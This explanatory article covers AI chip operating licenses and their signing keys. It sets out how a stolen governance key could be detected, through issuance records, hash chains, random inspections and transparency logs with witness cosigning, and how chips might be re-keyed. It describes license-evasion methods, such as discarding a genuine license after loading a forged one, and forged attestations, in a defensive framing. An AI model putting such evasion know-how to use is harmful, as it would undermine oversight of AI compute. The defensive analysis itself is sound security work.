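# Detecting stolen AI chip governance keys and replacing them on deployed chips

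## AI chip licenses and the keys behind them

AI chips, or AI accelerators, are processors built for the arithmetic behind training and running AI models. Developers of the most capable models need many thousands of them, so some researchers have proposed enforcing rules through the chips themselves. Under these proposals, a chip would work only while it held a current operating license from a public authority, or would load only firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls a device) that approved parties had signed.

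Both kinds of permission depend on a private signing key, which is a secret number. A governance key is any such key whose signatures determine what a governed AI chip may do. Anyone who copies one can produce permissions that chips accept as genuine. The authority must then detect the theft, even though the original key is still in place and working. It must also make chips already installed around the world accept signatures from a new key and reject those from the old one, a process called re-keying. As of December 2026, no country appears to run a general licensing system of this kind, so much of the evidence on theft and repair comes from other signing systems and applies only partly to AI chips.

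### Digital signatures

A digital signature is a number that a signer computes from a message and a private key. The private key has a matching public key, called the verification key, which the signer can give to anyone. A device with the message, the signature and the verification key can run a short calculation to check whether the signature matches the message, without needing a secret of its own. The check fails if even one digit of the message has changed since signing.

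In elliptic-curve schemes, a common family, the private key is a very large whole number *d*. The verification key is a point *Q* = *dG*, where *G* is a fixed public point on a curve and *dG* is the sum of *d* copies of *G* under the curve's addition rule. Computing *Q* from *d* takes a fraction of a second, but the scheme is secure only as long as nobody can work out *d* from *Q*.

A valid signature proves that someone applied the private key to exactly this message, but not who did so or with what authority. A license signed by a thief therefore passes the same check as one signed by the regulator. Nothing inside the chip can distinguish the two, so evidence of a forgery has to come from outside the chip.

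### Offline licensing as a firmware update

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes the simplest working version of an idea that Onni Aarne, Gabriel Kulp and their co-authors had outlined earlier that year. The scheme is "offline" because the chip needs no live connection to the authority. A license is a small file, and the owner of an isolated data center could request one by email and carry it in by hand.

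Each file holds a device ID that names one chip, a license ID, and a compute allowance in clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor. The authority signs the file with its license key. The chip then proceeds as follows:

1. At power-up it runs secure boot, a check that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature.
2. It looks in its own permanent memory for a license. The device ID must match the chip, the license ID must be higher than any the chip has used before, the allowance must be plausible (a negative number fails), and the signature must verify under the authority's verification key, which is part of the firmware.
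3. If no license passes, the chip reports that it has none and does no computation until one arrives.
4. If a license passes, the chip records the license ID so that the same file cannot work twice, and adds the allowance to a meter.
5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and looks for another license.

Petrie's sample license allows 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in a little under seven days. Clock cycles are a crude measure because they don't reflect what the chip is computing, but every AI chip can count them, and they track running time closely.

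The scheme's weak point is the memory that records used licenses. An owner who can restore that record to an earlier state can reuse one license forever. Petrie prefers to keep the record in eFuses, tiny on-chip fuses that a device can burn but not restore. A chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each license burns one fuse, 100 fuses spread over five years allow one license every 18 days. The authority would therefore have to grant a larger allowance with each license, and a chip could keep running for longer after the authority stopped issuing them. For chips without suitable memory, Petrie suggests that the chip produce a request containing random data at each start and unlock only when it receives a signed answer to that request.

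The design was attractive because it could be built quickly. Petrie estimated three months for a proof of concept and six for a sturdier version, with delivery to chips already sold. The design is vulnerable to physical attack because one firmware check protects the whole chip, but Petrie argues that such attacks require delicate hardware work that is hard to repeat on thousands of chips.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

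The following year, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) made the random request the main mechanism and moved the check into the circuitry. Its design spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each controls a minor but necessary operation, such as addition or data routing, and stops that operation when the block's own allowance runs out. The allowance starts at zero every time the chip powers on. To raise it, the block generates a 128-bit random number, the owner sends that number to the authority, and the authority returns a license valid only for that number.

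The random numbers prevent old licenses from being reused, as the record of used licenses did in 2024. An old license fails because the block now requires an answer to a different number. To show that repeats are not a concern, Petrie assumed a million chips with a thousand blocks each, two licenses per block per day, and five years of operation. That gives about 3.65 trillion licenses (the paper gives 36 trillion, an error that makes no practical difference). Since there are 2<sup>128</sup> possible numbers, the chance that a new number matches an old one is below one in 10<sup>24</sup>.

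An attacker with a laser or an ion beam would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would use the equivalent of about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100 data-center chip. Deploying them would take time because manufacturers can include them only in chips they have yet to design. Each round of licensing also requires the chip to send out roughly 10 kilobytes, which operators of isolated data centers may dislike.

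This redundancy does not protect against a stolen license key, because that one key can sign licenses that satisfy every block. Petrie lists the theft as a complete bypass. The random numbers do, however, limit what an intruder can do with brief access to the key. Under the 2024 design, an intruder who could use the key for one afternoon could sign years of licenses in advance for any chip whose device ID was known. Under the 2025 design, the intruder would need repeated access, because a license cannot be signed for a random number that the block has not yet generated. This protection depends on how tightly each license is limited. If a block accepts an enormous allowance, one forged license could keep it running until the next loss of power.

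### License keys, firmware keys and attestation keys

The authority holds the license key. A thief who has it can write licenses for every chip with the matching verification key and keep stolen or smuggled chips running. In the 2024 design, the thief could also sabotage a chip by giving it a license with an extremely high ID, because the chip would then reject all the lower-numbered licenses that the authority sent later.

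The firmware key, with which the manufacturer signs the software a chip will load, is the more powerful of the two governance keys in the 2024 design. The authority's verification key is part of the firmware there, so a thief who can sign firmware can remove the license check or swap in a different verification key. The 2025 blocks have their verification key in fixed wiring and treat everything outside themselves as untrusted, and a stolen firmware key alone should not unlock them. (Fixed wiring has drawbacks of its own when a key needs replacing.)

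A chip signs attestations, which are reports about its state, such as its firmware version, with a private key unique to it. The manufacturer keeps a list of the matching public keys. Someone who extracts a chip's attestation key can send false reports in that chip's name, for example that it has installed an update, but can't use the key to license or unlock anything. An attestation key is therefore not a governance key, although an authority would rely on attestation to learn whether a re-keying had worked.

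### What counts as a compromise

A governance key is compromised when someone can obtain valid signatures that the rightful holder did not intend to give. In the simplest case, a thief copies the key and can then sign anywhere, at any time, without accessing the authority's systems again.

An intruder may also use a key without copying it. Petrie recommends keeping license keys in hardware security modules, which sign on request and are designed never to release the key. However, an intruder who controls the computers that send requests to a module can still collect signatures. Evicting the intruder stops new forgeries, but existing ones remain valid, and the authority may not know whether the key itself was copied.

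Insiders don't need to break in. Petrie's 2024 paper includes the case of an employee at a chip manufacturer who slips a backdoor into firmware, which the company then signs through its normal procedure. Similarly, an official could approve licenses for a fictitious customer. In both cases, the signature is authentic, but the organization has signed something it shouldn't have.

Finally, an attacker may find a way to compute the private key from the verification key, perhaps with a quantum computer, and forge signatures without stealing the key from the authority. Replacing the key with another of the same type would not help, because the attacker could compute that one too. For this reason, Petrie wants different blocks on the same chip to use different algorithms, some of them quantum-resistant and some with no cryptography at all. Both papers propose splitting a key among several signers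 to protect against theft, but this gives no protection here if all the signers use the same broken scheme.

Owners can evade a license in many ways that don't involve a compromised key, and re-keying alone does not stop these. An owner might tamper with the meter, or load an old firmware release that has a genuine signature but a known flaw. The usual defense against old firmware is a rollback counter, a stored number that can only increase and that sets the oldest version a chip will load. Petrie warns that a flawed release stays usable indefinitely on any chip whose counter still permits it. Losing the license key is also a risk, because chips that depend on it would stop working permanently if every copy were destroyed. The authority therefore needs backups, but each one is another copy that could be stolen.

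### Where things stand in December 2026

Commercial chips already have some of the features that licensing needs. Petrie quotes Nvidia's March 2024 product brief for a version of the H100, which lists secure boot with code authentication, rollback protection and key revocation (the ability to stop accepting a signing key). A security component checks the firmware before the main processor may start. Petrie concluded that the H100 had the hardware features that offline licensing most needs, though it was unclear how much protected memory was free for recording used licenses. Nvidia built these functions to protect its own firmware. They let a chip reject software without the right signature, but they do not make the chip's operation depend on a government license.

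Nvidia has opposed going that far. In August 2025, it wrote that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", arguing that hackers would find a way to use them (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). Nvidia was objecting to secret access, and an openly documented licensing system would not be secret. But the worry about hackers applies equally to such a system, because attackers would try to steal its license keys.

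Legislators in the United States have focused on where chips are. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop the smuggling of advanced chips to China. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators he believes such smuggling is happening. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026. It gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered exports, so that officials can verify whether a chip has been illegally diverted. The mechanism may be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic on-site audits would qualify. A firmware license might also qualify, but the quoted text doesn't require one.

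Industry and the mandates' sponsors disagree about whether chip tracking is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to MIT Technology Review reporting relayed in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster says Nvidia put nothing in writing. The company did not respond to requests for confirmation.

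In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported on the move to attach the Chip Security Act and two other export-control measures to the annual defense bill. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the Asia provisions in the two versions. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott gave the last approval the three measures needed to join the package, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) also reports Scott's support, citing Politico. Congressional leaders then expected to release the final text within days, and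 the Chip Security Act was not yet law.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer companies that rent out AI computing, must use its Fleet Intelligence software, which lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software uses data from the servers and communication delays. The delay limits how far away a chip can be, because light in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond. A reply over fiber that arrives 10 milliseconds after the request was sent therefore cannot have come from more than about 1,000 kilometers away.

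A location check only produces a report, and Nvidia and the authorities decide how to respond to a bad one. With an operating license, the chip stops unless it receives a fresh signature. Someone who stole the keys behind a location check could lie about where chips are, while someone who stole a license key could decide which chips run. An authority could combine the two by requiring proof of location before issuing a license. Petrie's 2024 design allows the license application to include location, but neither the House text nor Nvidia's announcement links location checks to licenses.

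The number of accelerators that would need new keys is known only roughly, but it is probably in the millions. According to Nvidia's announcement, Fleet Intelligence is on more than 100,000 data-center chips, which is a minimum because it counts only the chips covered by one tool. Petrie's figure of a million chips is an assumption made for a calculation. The fleet's growth matters almost as much as its size. Petrie cites an analysis by Luke Emberson and David Owen that found the stock of computing power from Nvidia chips doubling every 10 months. If that pace continued and no chips retired, a better key arrangement in every new chip would cover half of all that computing power within 10 months of its introduction. The other half would be in older chips, whose keys could be changed only by whatever means their makers had provided.

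## When a stolen key can be detected, and how license records reveal it

Replacing the keys on millions of chips is expensive, so an authority will want good evidence of a theft before doing so. Copying a key produces no such evidence, because nothing changes on any chip until the thief signs something with the key.

### The limits of detection

*Automatically Detecting the Misuse of Secrets* (Milner, Cremers and colleagues, 2017) examines when the theft of a key can be detected in general. Nobody can detect the theft if the thief never visibly uses the key. It is also undetectable if the owner stops sending messages and the thief sends only what the owner would have sent, because everyone else sees what they would have seen without the theft. Detection becomes possible when the thief's actions differ from the owner's. Someone who steals a license key will usually have to act differently,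 since the point of the theft is to run chips that the authority would not license.

Email services that list a user's recent logins rely on this difference. A user who sees a login at an hour when they were asleep can conclude that someone else has the password. Milner and colleagues note that in practice people ignore such lists or can't remember when they logged in. In *Mitigating private key compromise* (2016), Yu had already designed a messaging protocol that lets users detect unauthorized use of their devices' keys. In the 2017 paper, Milner, Yu and their colleagues looked for checks that software could make without human help and act on at once, for example by revoking the key.

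Automatic action is safe only if false alarms never happen, and Milner and colleagues call a detection method sound if it meets that standard. Let a trace be the full list of events in one run of a system. A method is sound if, for every trace *tr* that the system can produce and every key *k*,

detect(*k*) ∈ *tr* ⇒ compromise(*k*) ∈ *tr*.

A detection method is sound if it raises an alarm about a key only in runs where an attacker obtained that key. Soundness doesn't measure how many thefts the method catches, so even a useless method that never raises an alarm is sound.

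Under this definition, an observer needs information that only a theft can explain. An alarm can depend only on what the observer has stored and received, so if an innocent run could have left the observer with exactly the same information, the alarm would go off in that run too, and the method would not be sound.

### Three kinds of evidence

Milner and colleagues prove that such information always takes one of three forms. One is a violation of the protocol, a message that no honest signer would ever produce. An example is a license with ten times the maximum allowance, if the authority's software cannot sign one. Anyone can recognize such a license without knowing what happened before, but a careful thief will not sign one.

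Two signed messages may also contradict each other. For example, two different licenses for the same chip might both be numbered 42. Each would look genuine, but an honest authority would not sign both. To notice the contradiction, someone has to keep one license until the other appears. That person can then show both to a court or a foreign government, which can check the signatures without having to trust them.

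The remaining form of evidence is a message that its supposed sender never sent. Milner and colleagues call this evidence acausal because an effect appears without its cause. The supposed sender recognizes it by comparing the message with a full record of its own actions. This is the most useful evidence for an authority, because even a thief who imitates genuine licenses perfectly can't avoid leaving it. It is harder to convince outsiders with it, because they can't rule out that the authority signed the license and then deleted its record of doing so.

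Detecting contradictions or acausal messages requires stored records. *Detecting the misuse of secrets* (2018), an Oxford doctoral thesis that develops the same theory, concludes that protocols for detecting misuse must be stateful, meaning that participants keep track of earlier events.

### Comparing chips with the issuance record

An authority can use its issuance record, a list of every license it has signed, to find evidence that its license key has been misused. If a chip attests to a license that is not in the record, someone has misused the key, provided that the record is complete and the chip's report is true.

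The authority may also want these reports to prevent owners from stockpiling licenses, which would let them keep their chips running after it stopped issuing new ones. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) therefore suggests that regulators require an attestation that a chip has used its existing licenses before they grant more. The authority could compare the same attestation with its issuance record with little extra work.

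Gaps in the record would cause false alarms. If a server signs a license and crashes before writing the entry, a genuine license will later look forged. The authority can prevent this by writing the entry before it signs, since a crash then leaves only a harmless entry without a license. An intruder might also add entries to cover forged licenses. This would be harder to hide if the authority published its signatures in a transparency log, an append-only public list.

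The certificates that identify websites provide a close precedent. Certificate authorities, the companies that issue them, run servers that browsers query to check whether a certificate is still valid. A query about a certificate that the authority never issued probably means the browser has received a forgery. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 80* (2012), a rule change by the industry's standards body, advised certificate authorities to monitor their servers for such queries and not to answer that the certificate was "good". In a mailing-list discussion of the rule (Stradling, Gutmann and Sleevi, 2017), Gutmann argued that "good" only meant "not revoked". Sleevi replied that the rules had long prohibited answering "good" for certificates that were never issued, and connected the monitoring to the break-in at the certificate authority DigiNotar.

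The precedent applies only in part. Browsers send these queries on behalf of users whom a forgery would harm, and who have no reason to suppress them. The owner of a chip running on forged licenses benefits from the forgery, and so has a reason to suppress the report. The authority therefore has to make the report a condition of something the owner wants, such as the next license.

Company login systems allow a similar comparison. After a user logs in, a central server signs a message, or token, that other services accept as proof of the login. NSA's *Detecting Abuse of Authentication Mechanisms* (2020) warned that attackers were abusing this trust to reach protected data, and the Storm-0558 intruders later forged login tokens with a stolen Microsoft key. Y-Security's *Detection Strategy for Forged SAML Tokens* (2025), a copy of guidance from the nonprofit MITRE, recommends looking for validly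 signed tokens with no matching earlier login. The company running the central server can usually see both the tokens and the logins. A licensing authority sees its own signatures, but it depends on chips and their owners to learn which licenses are in use.

### A forged license number 42

Suppose the authority has signed licenses 1 to 41 for a chip and the chip has used them all. A thief signs a license numbered 42 with a very large allowance. Under Petrie's 2024 design, the chip accepts it because 42 is higher than any number it has used. Some days later, the authority signs its own license 42, which the chip rejects because it has already used that number.

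An innocent owner would complain when a genuine license didn't work. A cloud company, for example, might call the authority and learn that an employee had loaded a forged license. An owner who took part would keep quiet, but the authority would still discover the forgery if it asked for a report from the chip before signing its own license 42. The chip would report number 42, while the issuance record would end at 41.

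The owner can get around this by changing the order of events. The owner first obtains a truthful report that the chip has used license 41 and sends it in to request license 42. The owner then loads the forged license 42 and throws away the genuine one when it arrives. From then on, the chip's number matches the authority's, and the next report looks normal.

Milner and colleagues describe the same weakness in a protocol where two people number their messages. A counter shows how many messages have gone by but nothing about their content, so an attacker who brings the two counts back into line leaves no trace. Their remedy is a chain of hashes. A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, and finding two inputs with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. After each license the chip would compute

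*h<sub>n</sub>* = *H*(*h*<sub>*n*−1</sub> ‖ *L<sub>n</sub>*),

where *H* is the hash function, *L<sub>n</sub>* is the full text of license *n*, and ‖ means that one piece of data follows the other. The authority computes the same chain from its issuance record. A forged license 42 has a different text from the genuine one and therefore gives a different *h*<sub>42</sub>. Every later value includes the earlier ones, so the difference never goes away.

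| Event | Highest license used by the chip | Highest license in the record | Chain values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip has used genuine licenses 1 to 41 | 41 | 41 | Match |
| Owner loads forged license 42 | 42 | 41 | Differ |
| Authority signs genuine license 42, which the owner discards | 42 | 42 | Differ |
| Chip uses genuine license 43 | 43 | 43 | Differ |

A thief who could predict the exact text of the next genuine license could sign an identical one early, and the chains would still match in the end. To prevent this, Milner and colleagues recommend putting unpredictable values in messages. A random number in every license would be enough.

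Storing the chain is harder than storing a counter. A typical hash has 256 bits and changes completely with each license, so a chip would soon run out of spare fuses to record it. The chip could sign the hash and keep it in ordinary memory, but Petrie points out that a signature alone does not stop an owner from restoring an older copy. The chip could instead sign the hash together with the number of burned fuses, so that an older copy would no longer match the fuses. It would also have to withstand an owner who cuts the power between burning a fuse and saving the new signed hash.

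Chaining could also help investigators learn how a theft happened. Milner and colleagues propose that each web certificate include a count or a hash that depends on the certificates the same authority issued before it. An authority could likewise put into each license a hash of the last license it signed for any chip. A thief who had copied the key but couldn't see the issuance record would not know the right hash, so the forgery would contradict a genuine license. If a forged license fit the chain, investigators would have reason to look for an intruder or a dishonest employee inside the authority.

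### Chips that keep no trace

The 2025 design does not allow these comparisons once a chip has lost power, because Petrie's security blocks keep no permanent list of the licenses they have used. If a thief ran a chip on forged licenses for a year and then switched it off, it would restart in the same condition as a chip that had never received one. Under the limit that Milner and colleagues proved, no examination of the restarted chip could support a sound alarm. At best, an inspector who reached the chip while it was still running might find an allowance that the authority had not granted.

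This design uses random numbers instead of the permanent memory that makes a forgery visible in the 2024 design. The random numbers limit what an intruder can do with brief access to the key, but they also make it harder to discover that someone is using a copied key.

Petrie also describes a block that has no random number generator. It combines its own ID with a license count stored in antifuses, which are tiny links that a high voltage makes permanently conductive. Daily licenses over five years would need about 2,000 antifuses. After a forged license 42, the block's next request would be for license 43 when the authority had signed only 41, an obvious gap. An owner could still hide the gap by requesting a genuine license 42 and discarding it, as before. The antifuses also need a high-voltage supply from outside the block, which Petrie warns an attacker may be able to disable.

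Petrie also suggests that the blocks could preserve more evidence by building up an audit log, with each block signing statements about the computations it had allowed. But a block needs a secret key to sign anything, and one advantage of the main design is that the chip holds no secrets for an attacker to extract.

### Chip reports can be forged

Every comparison so far assumes that the chip's report is true. An attack disclosed on October 28, 2025 weakens this assumption. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted attestation keys from current Intel server processors whose official status was up to date. With those keys, they could sign false reports that passed verification. They also passed the attestation checks for Nvidia Confidential Computing, a feature for running work on Nvidia chips in a protected mode, while the work ran without protection. The attack requires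 physical access to the server, and the equipment cost less than $1,000.

The researchers extracted the keys from Intel processors, not from an Nvidia chip. For the Nvidia result, they took a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer and presented it as their own. An AI chip that signed its own license reports might therefore be harder to compromise than a system that relies on the server around it, but an authority would be unwise to count on that. A chip's owner has unlimited physical access to it, and Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, which proposes a monitoring system for AI training, notes that hardware security specialists generally expect such access to defeat a chip's attestation.

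Intel and AMD do not design their products to protect against physical attacks like this, and they leave physical security to the data center. That may be reasonable for a customer who trusts the data center's operator, but a licensing system has to work even when the operator is cheating. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an analysis by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, adds that Intel cannot repair the affected processors with an update, and that a valid report shows which software is running but not who physically controls the machine.

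An owner who had a chip's attestation key could hide forged licenses even from a hash chain, because the owner receives all the genuine licenses and can work out the value the authority expects. An attacker could also falsely report a license that nobody signed, hoping to provoke the authority into replacing keys across the whole fleet. Milner and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in their own counter protocol, where an alarm identifies a single key only if the other party's key is safe. The authority can resolve the ambiguity about a reported license by asking for the license file. A file with a valid signature and no entry in the record proves that the license key was misused, whether or not the chip's own key is safe. Asking for files does not help against an owner who is hiding a forgery.

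### Weaker signals and false alarms

Other signs of theft are worth collecting even though they have innocent explanations. One is a renewal request or activity report for a chip that the authority believes no longer exists. To notice it, the authority needs a register that tracks each chip from fabrication to destruction. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes such a register and compares it to the accounts that nuclear operators keep of their material. The register will contain mistakes. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 data-center chips in which operators physically replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a fleet of a million chips would have 4,500 replacements a year, and someone could mark the wrong serial number as destroyed each time.

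Chips that keep running without renewal are also suspicious. If a location check shows that a chip has worked without a break for a month after its last one-week license, and the issuance record shows that it had no others in reserve, then something is wrong. Someone may have used a stolen key to forge licenses for the chip, but the owner may instead have tampered with the meter, in which case replacing the license key would achieve nothing.

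Odd signing times are a more direct sign of an intruder in the authority's own systems, though a burst of licenses signed at three in the morning could also come from a technician handling an urgent request. Checking signing times works only if the intruder uses the authority's equipment, because a thief with a copy of the key can sign on another computer at any hour. The MITRE guidance on login tokens includes a comparable check for unusual lifetimes and issuers.

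In a large fleet, even very accurate checks produce many false alarms. Suppose a million chips each send one report a day, and a check wrongly flags one genuine report in 100,000. The authority would receive 10 false alerts a day, or 3,650 a year. If the check also caught one real forgery a month, investigators would work through about 300 false alerts for each real forgery.

Two alerts in a row from the same chip can both be false, because errors tend to repeat. A wrong entry in the register will set off the same alert every day until someone corrects it. False pairs would be rare only if errors were independent. In that case, the chance of a chip giving false alerts on two given days would be one in 10 billion, and a fleet of a million chips would produce a false pair roughly once in 27 years. Because errors repeat, weak signals are better suited to choosing which chips to inspect than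 to triggering a change of keys.

### Random inspections

An inspector with physical access can read a chip's license memory and look for damage from tampering. Shavit argues that most hardware attacks leave physical marks that are very hard to hide from a later inspection, so inspections can catch some owners whose chips send false reports.

Inspecting a random sample may be enough. If a fraction *f* of the chips run on forged licenses, one random check misses them with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* independent checks all miss with probability (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The probability of finding at least one is therefore

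1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With *f* = 1%, this reaches 95% when *n* is at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99, or about 298.1, so 299 checks are enough. That number is about the same for ten thousand chips as for ten million, but it depends heavily on *f*. If 0.1% of chips run on forged licenses, the authority needs 2,995 checks, and if only 100 chips in a million do, it needs almost 30,000.

These figures assume that an inspector always recognizes a forgery. Shavit plans searches for forbidden AI training runs with a similar formula, which multiplies the fraction of chips involved by the chance that a chip has stored evidence of the run. For licenses, if a chip that has used a forgery still holds evidence of it with probability *q*, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *fq*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *f* at 1% and *q* at one half, the required number of checks doubles to 598. For a chip of Petrie's 2025 design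 that has lost power, *q* is zero, so no number of inspections can reveal the forgery.

Sampling chips worldwide would take a large but realistic organization. Shavit considered a world with 10 million AI chips, each three times as fast as an H100. About 232,000 chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations within 30 days of its end. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. A thief running only a few hundred chips on forged licenses would be harder to find than a training run of that size.

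Inspectors need to choose the chips themselves. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends short-notice visits at random times, during which inspectors name chips by their unique identifiers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that officials could instead ask an owner to send a particular chip to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. If the Chip Security Act led to on-site audits of chip locations, inspectors could read license memory on the same visits.

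Owners may try to deceive inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment in which US prosecutors accuse three men connected with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replica servers, with copied labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines that had already left. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that equipment works, and consider attestation from a powered-on chip stronger evidence than a serial number.

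More fundamentally, the formula covers only the list of chips from which inspectors draw their sample. A thief gains most by forging licenses for smuggled chips, because the authority would refuse to license them. If all the chips with forged licenses are missing from the list, *f* is zero for the listed chips, and inspectors will find no forgeries however many checks they make. The International Atomic Energy Agency had a similar problem in Iraq. It relied heavily on inspections of known facilities, and Avellar and Grunewald write that this contributed to its failure to detect the country's secret nuclear weapons program. The agency later began to assess each country as a whole, using a wider range of information.

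Inspectors would reduce this problem by choosing serial numbers from the manufacturer's production records rather than from an owner's inventory. The sample would then include smuggled chips, which their owners of record could not produce. A missing chip shows that someone has diverted it, but not that it is running or that anyone has stolen a key. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that an evader relying on untracked chips would need to smuggle or fabricate them on a large scale. It also notes that many chips already in use lack licensing mechanisms and can't receive them later. Those chips need no forged licenses, so inspecting them would reveal nothing about a stolen license key.

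For chips that no list covers, the authority depends on people who know about them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* recommends collecting tips from insiders and giving inspectors broad powers to interview staff. An informant could prove the theft with a copy of one forged license, even without leading the authority to a hidden data center, because the authority could verify the license's signature and see that the issuance record had no matching entry.

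## Public logs of every signature

The methods described so far rely on a report from a chip, an inspector or an informant to reveal a forged license, and the authority may never get one about a smuggled chip. A transparency log, which is a public record of signed licenses, removes the need for such a report. If chips refuse every license that comes without proof of publication, a thief has to publish each forgery before it will work, and the authority can find it by reading the log.

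Websites already rely on such a system, called Certificate Transparency. The 2011 break-in at DigiNotar, which led to hundreds of false certificates, prompted its creation. Many modern browsers reject a certificate unless it comes with signed evidence that at least two public logs have recorded it, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025).

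### How a log proves what it contains

A log's operator arranges the entries in a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes topped by one short value that depends on every entry. Suppose a log holds four licenses, *A*, *B*, *C* and *D*. The operator hashes each one to get *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and then hashes the results in pairs until a single value remains:

*e* = *H*(*a* ‖ *b*), *f* = *H*(*c* ‖ *d*), *r* = *H*(*e* ‖ *f*).

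The last value, *r*, is the root hash. It changes if any digit of any license changes. The operator signs it together with the number of entries, and the result is called a tree head. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021), the operator also puts a 0 byte in front of each entry and a 1 byte in front of each pair before hashing, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

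In an inclusion proof, the operator shows that *C* is in the log by supplying *d* and *e*. Anyone who has license *C* can compute *c*, combine it with *d* to get *f*, combine *e* with *f* to get *r*, and compare *r* with the signed root hash. To fake an inclusion proof for a license outside the tree, an attacker would have to find two inputs with the same hash.

Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. A million chips receiving one license a day each produce 365 million entries in a year. That is between 2<sup>28</sup> and 2<sup>29</sup>, so a proof needs at most 29 hashes, or 928 bytes at 32 bytes each. Five years of licenses in the same log would bring it to 31 hashes. Logs of roughly this size already exist. A Let's Encrypt log for a six-month range of certificates closed with 144,660,325 entries, while a million chips would produce about 182 million in six months.

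The operator also has to show that it has only added entries to the log. Suppose a reader last saw the log when it held three licenses and its root hash was *H*(*e* ‖ *c*). The operator now supplies *c*, *d* and *e*. The reader checks that *H*(*e* ‖ *c*) equals the old root hash and that *H*(*e* ‖ *H*(*c* ‖ *d*)) equals the new one. Because both calculations use *e* and *c*, the first three licenses must be unchanged. Laurie and colleagues show that such a consistency proof needs at most ⌈log<sub>2</sub> *n*⌉ + 1 hashes for a log of *n* entries, which is 30 for the year of licenses.

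Neither proof shows whether an entry belongs in the log, so someone has to run a monitor to check. A monitor is a program that downloads all new entries, rebuilds the tree to confirm that none are missing, and looks for unexpected ones. A licensing authority's monitor would compare each entry with the issuance record, just as the authority would do with a license reported by a chip.

### Different logs for different readers

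A dishonest operator could keep two trees. One would contain a forged license and supply the proof the chip demands. The operator would show monitors the other, which would omit the forgery. Both trees would grow correctly, so neither would fail a consistency check. Möller (2025), in *Exploring transparency apps for the Tillitis TKey*, calls this a split-view attack. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their auditing methods do not prevent it, and that users therefore have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

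Even if a log's operator is honest, a thief with the log's signing key can build a second tree elsewhere. Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* that an attacker with the keys of any one certificate authority and any two logs could secretly defeat Certificate Transparency.

The CoSi protocol has independent parties, called witnesses, countersign an authority's statements. The authority sends each new statement to its witnesses, and users accept it only if enough of them have signed it. An attacker must then either control that many witnesses or show the forgery to at least one honest one. Witnesses can put a statement on public record even if they don't know whether it is correct. Collecting and checking hundreds of separate signatures would be slow, so CoSi combines them into one signature of about 100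 bytes. In a test with simulated network delays, 8,000 witnesses cosigned a statement in about two seconds.

Sigsum is an open-source system for logging signatures of any kind. Its witnesses sign the log's tree heads but do not examine individual entries. Each witness stores the last tree head it signed and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. An honest witness will therefore not sign two conflicting versions of a log. Sigsum's designers assume an attacker who controls the signer's key and distribution system, the log and its key, and some of the witnesses. They consider the system secure if a monitor can still discover every signature that a user would accept.

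This works only if the chip and the monitor have an honest witness in common. In a 2022 exchange on the Sigsum mailing list, one participant noted that a cosignature does not rule out a split view, but shows only that nobody has presented one to that witness. Suppose the chip and the monitor each require *k* cosignatures from the same *n* witnesses, of which *t* are corrupt. Any two groups of *k* witnesses have at least 2*k* − *n* members in common, so they are certain to share an honest one if

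2*k* − *n* > *t*.

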